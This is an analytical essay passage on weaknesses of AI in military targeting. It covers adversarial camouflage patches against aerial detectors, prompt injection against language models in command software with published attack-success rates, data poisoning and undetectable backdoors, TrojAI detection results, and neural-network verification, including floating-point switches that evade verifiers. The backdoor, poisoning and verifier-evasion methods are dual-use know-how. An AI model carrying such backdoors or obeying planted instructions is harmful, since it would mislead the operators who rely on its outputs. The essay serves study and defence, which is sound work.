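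A random pattern on the roof cut detection accuracy to 20 percent, which accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. By this measure, most of the loss came from covering the roof with any pattern. Woo and Lee instead attribute it mainly to their designed patterns. The detector's confidence supports them, since the designed roof patch reduced it by 73 percent and the random one by 29 percent.

The choice of measure also affects their conclusion about weather. They found no benefit in designing patches under simulated fog, rain and snow, because those patches lowered confidence less than patches designed without simulated weather. But they lowered accuracy more in every position tested.

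In the outdoor tests, cameras filmed cars from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. On a street, printed roof patches reduced the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. The strips had lowered confidence most in the computer tests, but on the street they reduced it only to 43 and 75 percent, perhaps because small errors in laying them out matter more. In a car park, one roof patch reduced confidence to 21 percent of normal in shade, and two others reduced it to 51 and 75 percent in sun. The table of these results in Woo and Lee's paper cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

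Even the weakest of these patches might protect a tank from the example drone. If the tank's score fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 0.95 to 0.71, well below the firing threshold. A high threshold makes the drone less likely to fire at a bus but makes a tank easier to hide.

The two aerial studies report different results for how well a printed pattern works against a detector. They attacked different detectors, and Shrestha and colleagues placed tighter limits on the pattern's colour and design. Shrestha and colleagues also counted missed vehicles, whereas Woo and Lee's outdoor figures measure the detector's confidence. Neither study tested a military vehicle against a military recogniser.

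Ground-level tests also show that patches weaken with distance. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's precision against a printed patch rose from 60 percent at close range to 85 percent at nine metres, and brighter light weakened the patch. The wearable patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) worked best from the front at 1 to 1.5 metres, which is much too close to show how they would work against a drone overhead.

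A bright adversarial pattern may make a soldier harder for software to detect but easier for a person to see. *VFACamou* (2026) therefore matches the colours of its clothing pattern to the surroundings, and reports that the pattern significantly reduced detection by several networks while still blending in.

### Decoys, heat and radar

Armies deceived human observers long before recognition software existed. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* describes the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up in England before D-Day. German analysts saw them in reconnaissance photographs and took them for an army about to invade at Calais. In 2022 the Washington Post reported that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, after Russian drones spotted them and passed on their positions.

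Both decoys were meant to fool people looking at pictures. They might well fool a recogniser too, and their makers would not need access to its weights, because a good copy of a tank looks like a tank in any camera's images. An adversarial patch is designed to fool the recogniser, and a person looking at the same picture would usually still see the tank underneath.

Other sensors have to be fooled in other ways. A thermal camera records heat, so a cold wooden launcher may be recognisable as a decoy unless its makers add a heater. Insulating covers can hide the heat of a real vehicle. Radar measures echoes, so a small arrangement of metal plates that reflects the beam straight back can look like a much larger object. A pattern of coloured ink has little effect on either sensor, so an enemy who faces a weapon with several sensors has to fool all of them consistently.

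### Hidden instructions for language models

Military command software increasingly includes language models, such as Claude, which US Central Command reportedly used through Maven. Such a model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it analyses as one sequence of text, some of which may come from the enemy. The drone's radio parser separates commands from other content by fixed rules, which engineers can prove correct, whereas a language model has only learned from examples which parts of the text to obey.

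*Prompt injection* hides an instruction in material that the model will read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction for an assistant to forward a month of internal messages. In command software, a captured document might contain a hidden instruction to put a certain depot last on the target list. This could change which targets a commander sees, though it would not by itself arm a warhead.

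The security company Gray Swan tested models on 1,804 such attacks from public competitions, across 37 scenarios. The table gives the figures Anthropic published in September 2026 for the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
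| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attackers succeeded 9.2 percent of the time within 15 attempts against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from any other developer, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most of the others. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a computer through the screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1 percent of the time within 15 attempts.

OpenAI's own tests used different attacks, so the results are not directly comparable. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, instructions hidden in material such as emails and files succeeded in 3.77 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, which has since been superseded. Direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time.

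An enemy can try far more than 15 times. Gray Swan's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07 percent. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would give about an even chance of at least one success. In practice the chance seems to rise more slowly. VentureBeat reported in February that when an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. If those attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded within the first 30. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 percent.

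Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist all of them and still be vulnerable to a new one. Gray Swan's scenarios covered coding, tool use and office-style computer work, so the rates for military command software could be quite different.

### How serious is the weakness?

The Belfer Center attributes attacks on AI to "inherent limitations" in the algorithms that nobody can currently fix. It argues that a training set is finite, while an attacker can invent endless variations. Amoroso and colleagues also say no patches exist and conclude that a human must be able to step in when the machine fails.

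RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) found that many attacks meant to hide objects from military AI are infeasible, because the attacker needs too much knowledge and has no practical way to deliver them. Older methods of concealment are often cheaper and work better. A test also led by Hartnett found that attacking overhead detectors with printed patches was substantially harder than earlier work had suggested.

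These two positions are mostly compatible. The Belfer Center is right that fixing the code won't remove the weakness, because the code contains no mistake. But its opening example, in which $1.50 of tape makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a green light, makes physical attacks sound much easier than they have proved to be from the air.

The sceptical case has limits too. Zhang and colleagues studied only concealment, so their findings do not cover a pattern that makes a bus look like a tank. Attackers can also get some of the knowledge they lack from captured drones. And if a net or a sheet of plywood hides a tank better than an adversarial patch does, that only reduces the concern about patches. The drone still misses the tank, which Directive 3000.09 counts as a failure.

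The D-Day tanks show that replacing the recogniser with a person would not end deception. But people can discuss what they have seen and change their minds within hours, while every drone with the same weights will keep making the same mistake until someone retrains the network.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

When a drone strikes the wrong vehicle, investigators may be unable to tell whether the enemy caused the error, and a government might retaliate for an attack that never took place. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a report RAND Europe produced for the British Foreign Office, concludes from five scenarios that the difficulty of distinguishing malfunctions from deliberate attacks, and of identifying an attacker, creates opportunities for miscalculation and mistrust.

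Attacks that manipulate what a drone sees leave little evidence because they do not change its software, whereas breaking into a computer may leave altered files or log entries. In one experiment that Amoroso and colleagues describe, researchers made a network read a stop sign as a 30-mph speed limit by projecting light onto it, which leaves no trace once the projector is off.

The fewer ordinary errors a recogniser makes, the easier it is to tell whether a failure was caused by an attack. Suppose a drone meets 10,000 vehicles, the enemy manipulates 100 of the encounters, and half of those attempts work. If the recogniser also gets 2 percent of the other 9,900 wrong, there will be 198 ordinary errors and 50 successful attacks, so attacks cause only about one failure in five. If the ordinary error rate is 0.2 percent, there will be about 20 ordinary errors, and attacks cause roughly seven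 failures in ten.

RAND's findings come from scenarios, so they show what could happen but not how likely it is. RAND found that attacks on AI may favour the offence, but this depends heavily on which system is fooled. Blinding an air-defence network would help the attacking side, while a pattern that hides a tank from a strike drone would help the defending side. A more worrying finding is that an attack on the conventional side of a command network that also carries nuclear communications could accidentally disrupt the nuclear side and risk escalation.

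RAND recommends a review after every significant incident to establish the cause. For a strike drone, reviewers would need the images its recogniser processed in the last seconds before impact. The explosion may have destroyed the onboard copy, and if the enemy was jamming the video link, the operator will not have a copy.

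## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

An attacker with access to the drone's recogniser during development can plant a backdoor by altering the training data or the weights, and so does not need to find a weakness later. The recogniser then works normally until a chosen trigger, such as a marking on a vehicle, comes into view.

### How a backdoor gets in

Suppose an enemy wants the drone to overlook any tank that carries an orange triangle. Among the makers' $N$ honest training pictures, the enemy slips in $k$ pictures $x'_j$ of tanks with the triangle, carrying the false label $t$, "no vehicle". Training now tries to make this total small:

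$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_w(x_i),\,y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{k} L(f_w(x'_j),\,t)$$

Reducing one sum barely interferes with reducing the other, because no clean image contains the triangle. A large network can learn to recognise tanks from the first sum and the exception from the second.

An ordinary accuracy test uses new, unaltered pictures, so it estimates only the first sum. If none of 10,000 test pictures contains the triangle, the poisoned recogniser can score as well as a clean one. A tester who suspects that a marking triggers the fault still has to guess which marking. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that work only on one type of object, in one position or in one colour. Testing 50 shapes in 10 colours and 20 positions on 10 vehicle types would take 100,000 combinations, and could still miss a trigger that isn't a shape,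 such as a tint over the whole picture.

The effect can be just as narrow. In one of their examples, a network detects every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it. A similar backdoor in the strike drone would hide one tank but not the vehicles beside it.

Reese and colleagues list three places where an attacker can insert a backdoor: the training data, the weights and the network's structure. Some large public image collections are spread over many web domains, and when a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve altered pictures to everyone who downloads the collection. Checking the labels doesn't always reveal the tampering, since researchers have poisoned networks with pictures that looked correctly labelled. Someone with access to the model file can change the weights directly. An attacker can also build the backdoor into a standard component of the network, such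 as the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input.

A programmer who wanted the same effect in the firing check would have to write a line of code such as "if the picture contains an orange triangle, do not arm". Reviewers could read that line, though they might miss it, especially if the programmer disguised it. A proof that the check arms whenever its five conditions hold would also fail. The recogniser has no such line, because its exception is stored among the weights it uses to recognise tanks.

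Backdoors also avoid some of the limits of printed patches. A patch has to exploit a weakness the network already has, and patches tested from the air often lost their effect as height or angle changed. An attacker who poisons the training data chooses the marking first and can pick one that shows up clearly on a drone's camera.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by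 a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the trigger, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model, when it was trained on its standard amount of data, and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

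The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers gave finished models a little extra training. They taught one model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In a separate experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

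The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, although ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, says the result holds for a language model "of any size". Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or demonstrate a complete attack on a model in use.

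The study is even less informative about targeting systems, because it included no image recogniser and gibberish is a much simpler response than, say, moving one depot down a target list whenever a code word appears. The number of documents needed for that is unknown. Access also differs, because anyone can publish text on the web, but if an army takes its own training photographs, an enemy has to get 250 altered ones past the people who collect and label them. The result still undermines the common reassurance that a huge collection will dilute a few bad examples.

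### When a backdoor is mathematically undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest company training a model for a client can plant a backdoor that even close inspection of the finished model won't reveal. "Undetectable" means that no program running in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The paper gives two constructions, which rest on different assumptions.

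The first method hides the backdoor from a client who can run the model but not read its weights. It uses a *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The company adds a signature check to the model. If the fine detail of an input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the company wants. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. This works for any model if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe there are. But a client who can read the weights might notice the signature check.

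The second construction survives that inspection. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers that stay in the finished network. The company runs the agreed method on the agreed data but draws those numbers from a source with a secret pattern. Telling them from truly random numbers is as hard as certain problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption meant to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Another version of the construction relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a random network of connections. In both versions, a client with the weights, the training data and the random numbers still cannot detect the backdoor unless the underlying problem turns out to be easy.

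This stronger result covers only networks with one hidden layer, in which training adjusts just the final weights. The drone's recogniser has many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive ordinary training. Their triggers are also small, exact changes to the input, and an enemy would have to deliver them through a camera that adds blur and noise. Error-correcting codes could make the signature version less fragile, but the paper does not test a physical trigger.

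Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison labels has less power than a dishonest trainer. If a model can learn the trigger rule from $k$ labelled examples, a defender with $k$ such examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

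The defender still needs the examples, which are hard to get before the first failure. For the drone, they might come from pictures saved during missions on which it missed a tank. The proof also covers only working out the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

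Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers on a clock face of size $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. Instead of asking it for $x + y$, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

$$(x + u) + (y - u)$$

The program now computes three sums involving random numbers, none of which is the user's original sum, $x + y$. All three are right about 61 percent of the time ($0.85^3$). If the user repeats this with fresh values of $u$ and takes the most common answer, the errors almost disappear. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular $x + y$ would gain nothing.

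The method works for addition because the answer for one input is related to the answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues extend it to tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes/no rules, including small decision trees. It does not yet apply to the recogniser, because nobody knows a rule that relates the correct label of one tank picture to the labels of others. For example, adding two photographs together does not produce a third whose correct label follows from the labels of the first two.

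The 2022 paper proposed another remedy, which is to average the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. This neutralises a trigger only if the trigger changes the input much less than the noise does, so a dishonest trainer who expects this defence can use a larger trigger. Retraining may not fix the model either, because the same paper shows how to rebuild any network so that the usual training method leaves it unchanged.

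### TrojAI's detection results

The theorems describe the worst case, and the backdoors attackers plant may be cruder. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 to see whether a buyer could find backdoors in finished models. Its testers built 19,264 networks, about half with backdoors. Research teams wrote detectors, which the testers ran on networks the teams had not seen.

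The teams settled on two main methods. *Weight analysis* looks for unusual statistics in a network's weights. It is fast but becomes much less effective on large networks. *Trigger inversion* searches for a small change that makes the network give the same wrong answer for many different inputs. It needs far more computing but was arguably the more successful method.

The table shows the best trigger-inversion scores in several rounds, as Reese and colleagues report them. The score, AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

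| What the networks did | Round | Networks in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified images | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Found objects in images | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Found objects in images | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Identified malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generated text | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

Scores are high in the object-finding rounds, which are the closest to the drone's recogniser. The perfect score for text is less impressive than it looks, because the test set was small and every backdoor in that round produced a fixed sentence. The leading detector exploited the tendency of a backdoored model to complete its sentence when given the first word.

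Every backdoor in the text round also had to work more than 95 percent of the time. The testers later took the four detectors that had earned perfect scores and ran them on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Their performance varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Less reliable backdoors made little difference in an earlier question-answering round, where the median score fell by less than 0.05. An enemy might well accept a less reliable backdoor, since a marking that hides half of its tanks is still useful.

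Detectors also transferred badly between rounds. One team did well on the third round of image networks and poorly on the second and fourth, though some teams' later detectors covered more rounds. In the object-finding rounds, teams could practise on more than 120 networks that the testers had labelled as clean or backdoored. A buyer of one weapon is unlikely to have such a set, although most teams adapted their methods to work with few or no poisoned examples.

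False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean networks learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and detectors can mistake these "natural trojans" for planted ones. When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If 10 models out of 1,000 have backdoors, it will flag 9 of them and 99 clean models, so only one alarm in 12 will be real. For a weapon, some false alarms may still be worth investigating, and an enemy could also exploit a natural trojan.

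Reese and colleagues also ran detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. They say hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary backdoors, but the detectors miss weak or unfamiliar ones, so they cannot show that none exist.

### Buying a commercial model

The Pentagon already gives its staff access to commercial language models through the GenAI.mil platform, according to ExecutiveGov. A buyer of such models usually cannot see the training data or how the models were trained, so it depends heavily on what the seller can document.

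*Provenance records* list where each piece of training data came from and who has changed it since. If the records include a *cryptographic hash*, a short number that changes when the file does, they can expose a picture that someone swapped after collection, as in the expired-domain attack. They also help investigators trace which models used a source that turns out to be bad. In 2025 guidance, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommended provenance checks during collection, along with quality control. But the records can be accurate even when the pictures are misleading, as they would be if the enemy painted triangles on its own vehicles while the other side was photographing them.

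A *signed model file* carries a digital signature from its maker. The drone's computer could check the signature before each mission and refuse weights that someone had altered in a depot or on a server. This check detects tampering after the signing, but not a backdoor that was already in the file when the maker signed it. An insider with legitimate access to the training system can plant such a backdoor. Reuters relayed a report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance had sabotaged model training by altering code, which suggests that even junior staff can have enough access.

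*Trusted training* goes further by having the army train the model on its own computers, or ask the contractor to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The 2022 theorem exposes a gap in such proofs, because the second construction follows the program and the data exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. The army would therefore have to supply those numbers itself, require proof that the contractor drew them honestly, or have several organisations, at least one of them honest, generate them together. Such proofs take much more computing than the training alone. The army must also be able to specify the training program, but it often hires a contractor because it lacks that expertise. The proofs also do not protect against poisoned data, because a model trained correctly on poisoned examples will still learn the backdoor.

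If the seller offers only network access to the model, the buyer cannot check a signature on the weights or run detectors that need them. The seller could also replace the model at any time. For anything that influences targeting, a buyer has good reason to insist on a fixed copy of the weights, the training records, and the right to inspect both.

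## Proving properties of a trained network

Accuracy tests, attack searches and backdoor detectors can all miss failures. Neural network verifiers are designed to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, as formal verification does for written code. They treat the trained network as one very long formula with fixed weights.

Most verifiers work on one question. Take a picture $x$ and let every pixel become brighter or darker by at most $\varepsilon$. Does the network give the same label to every picture $x'$ within that limit? In symbols, the claim is

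$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

A proof of this claim is a *robustness certificate* for $x$. If the picture has 10,000 pixels and each may change by up to five brightness levels, the certificate covers about $10^{10414}$ pictures, far too many to test one by one. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if it can prove every true one.

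### Bounding a small network

Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units, in which a positive score means "tank":

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2 + 0.3$$

With inputs of 1 and 0.5, the score is 0.3. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. *Interval bound propagation* bounds the score with the least computation, by working out the range of each quantity in turn.

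1. The input $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is smallest at 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and largest at 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so $h_1$ lies between 0.3 and 0.7.
3. The same reasoning puts $h_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7.
4. The score therefore lies between 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1 and 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7.

This range includes negative numbers, so it does not prove the property. The calculation combined the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, but these cannot occur together, because one requires $x_1 = 0.9$ and the other requires $x_1 = 1.1$.

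An exact analysis keeps track of that connection. Both units receive positive numbers for every allowed input, so they change nothing and the formula simplifies:

$$\text{score} = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 - 2x_2$$

Since $x_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the score lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The network says "tank" for every allowed input.

*Branching* can also make the crude method work. If a verifier cuts the range of $x_1$ into four strips of width 0.05 and repeats the interval calculation on each, every strip gives a score between 0.05 and 0.55. The strips together cover all the allowed inputs, so this is also a proof. Two strips would not be enough, because their lower bound is exactly zero. Verifiers that use *branch and bound* compute bounds with a fast method and split only the regions where those bounds fail to prove the property.

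Splitting the input ranges works when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 regions, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour photograph gives about $10^{925}$. For images, verifiers usually split on the ReLU units instead.

### Why exact answers become expensive

If the attacker can change each input by up to 0.3, $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.1 to 1.1. The first unit may now be on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero), and the formula for the score depends on which it is. An exact verifier can solve the two cases separately as easy linear problems. But $n$ undecided units have up to $2^n$ combinations, the same growth that makes it impractical to test every path through a program.

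A verifier can avoid a split by enclosing the unit's output between straight lines. For the first unit, the upper line runs from 0 at the left end of the range to 1.1 at the right end. It overestimates the output by at most 0.09, but such errors accumulate from layer to layer. No method could prove the claim in this case, because it is now false. Inputs of 1 and 0.8 give a score of −0.3.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any allowed input makes a ReLU network break a given property is *NP-complete*, so a fast method for all ReLU networks is very unlikely to exist. A proposed input is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one that breaks the property is as hard as a large family of well-known search problems. Every known method for those problems can take exponentially long in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe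 that no method avoids this.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle lists $n$ conditions, each naming three yes/no statements of which at least one must hold, and asks whether some set of answers meets every condition. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are 1 for "holds" and 0 for "does not hold", one ReLU unit can check a condition:

$$y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

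The result is 1 if at least one statement holds and 0 if none does. The network adds up the results for all $n$ conditions, and the total can reach $n$ only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. (Further units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

Like Rice's theorem for programs, this result does not rule out verifying particular networks. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the mismatch, and splits into cases only after five repairs of the same unit. In their tests, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

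Proof time still rises quickly as the allowed change to the input grows, because more units could then be either active or inactive. For one input to a small network designed for aircraft, Katz and colleagues needed 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Larger networks have more units for a verifier to decide, and looser bounds in early layers leave more of the later units undecided. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a leading verifier left 6.6 percent of questions about one classifier of small photographs unanswered after 1,000 seconds each, and 14.3 percent when the network was wider. Widening a similar network trained to resist larger changes made almost no difference to the share left unanswered, so size is only part of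 the explanation.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run competing verifiers on the same questions, each with a time limit. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026. The main track had 3,373 questions, and most tools ran on a cloud machine with one graphics processor. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching. It solved 3,164 questions, or 94 percent, by proving 1,982 claims and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its makers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

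| Benchmark | Task of the network | Approximate number of weights | Time limit per question | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft to turn | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Classifies small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifies small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
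| TinyImageNet | Classifies small photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The 94 percent figure depends on the mix of questions. Nearly a third come from safeNLP, whose networks are tiny, and without them the share falls to 91 percent. The designers of several picture benchmarks had removed questions that a simple method could answer, which lowers the figure. A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard its questions are. VGGNet16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its questions allow only one pixel to change. The ViT networks are small, but their transformer design includes operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their questions allow every pixel to change by one brightness level.

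The benchmark closest to the strike drone uses a cut-down version of the YOLO detector. The verifier must prove that, after any allowed change to the image, at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. But the images are only 52 by 52 pixels, and the benchmark's designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one.

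Results for traffic signs were much worse. No tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them. One of the three networks correctly labels 96 percent of ordinary German test signs.

Verifiers are programs and have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but under the contest's rules a claimed proof counts as correct unless another tool refutes it. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT questions, 77 more than the winner. The designers had removed most questions that had counterexamples, so the contest could not show whether ACT was better than the other tools or mistaken. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, as proof tools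 for ordinary code already do.

### ACAS Xu, a network with a usable specification

ACAS Xu is a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. It began as a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Developers therefore trained 45 networks to imitate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs (the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

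Every input is a physical quantity, so experts can state rules in numbers. Under one rule, the network must advise a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Another rule forbids advising "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

In 2017 Reluplex took more than four and a half days of computing time to prove one such property for 41 of the networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. For a different property, it found an input on which the network contradicted the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network. By 2026 three verifiers could answer each of the 186 questions about these properties within 116 seconds.

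One property in this specification was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score when that advice was a turn.

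The proofs cover only the network's advice. To show that aircraft following it will not collide, engineers would also need accurate sensors and a model of how the aircraft move.

### When the deployed network differs from the proved one

Most verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers store only a limited number of digits. The Patriot battery at Dhahran lost track of a Scud because of a rounding error of this kind. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again, because the format has no room for the extra digit. The sum

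$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$$

therefore comes out as 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used this sum as a hidden switch in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network correctly classified 98.11 percent of test pictures in one format and 0.11 percent in the other. They tested eight well-known verifiers in ten configurations, and none detected the switch.

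The order in which numbers are added can also act as a trigger, because rounding makes the sum depend on that order. One altered network worked normally when a graphics processor handled ten pictures at a time but failed when it handled them one at a time. All the verifiers detected that version. Six of the ten verifier configurations missed a subtler version that failed in only one of eight computing set-ups.

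A contractor might certify the drone's recogniser on a workstation and then convert it to a shorter number format for the onboard computer. An accuracy test on the drone's own hardware would immediately reveal the switches above, because almost every label would be wrong. But Szász and colleagues show that an attacker can design such a switch to change the network's behaviour in any way. For example, it could enable a backdoor that is triggered only when a vehicle also carries a certain marking.

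Rounding matters much less in networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a quick check based on a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, a limit on how fast the score can change as the input moves. If $m$ is the network's margin in favour of its chosen label, the check certifies every input within distance $\varepsilon$ when

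$$m > L\varepsilon$$

In the two-input example, $m$ is 0.3 and $L$ is 2, so the label is safe within a distance of 0.15. The farthest corner of the allowed region is 0.14 away, so this check also proves the example.

For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at distances below about two millionths, far less than one brightness level in one pixel. A search at the distances researchers normally use found none. Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors about a million times larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. For the altered version of a network that classifies colour photographs, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 percent of those issued.

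Murray also proposes requiring a larger margin that allows for the worst possible rounding error. A computer has checked the theory behind this method, but not the Python program that applies it. The program takes milliseconds per input but handles only simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

Rounding can invalidate other kinds of proof too. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the 32-bit version of SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, sometimes decreases as its input grows, although the exact function never does. A proof that a higher reading always gives a higher score could therefore hold for the formula but not for the program.

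### Stable answers and correct answers

A robustness proof shows that a network's label is stable, even if the label is wrong. If the recogniser labels a school bus as a tank by a wide margin, a verifier can validly certify that the label will stay the same after every small change to the picture. To prove the label correct, the verifier would need a specification that defines the correct label for every picture.

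Engineers trained a network because they could not write such a definition for "tank". No such definition can exist for "combatant", because two identical pictures can require different answers. The laws of war protect a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. The facts that decide a person's status may lie outside the picture.

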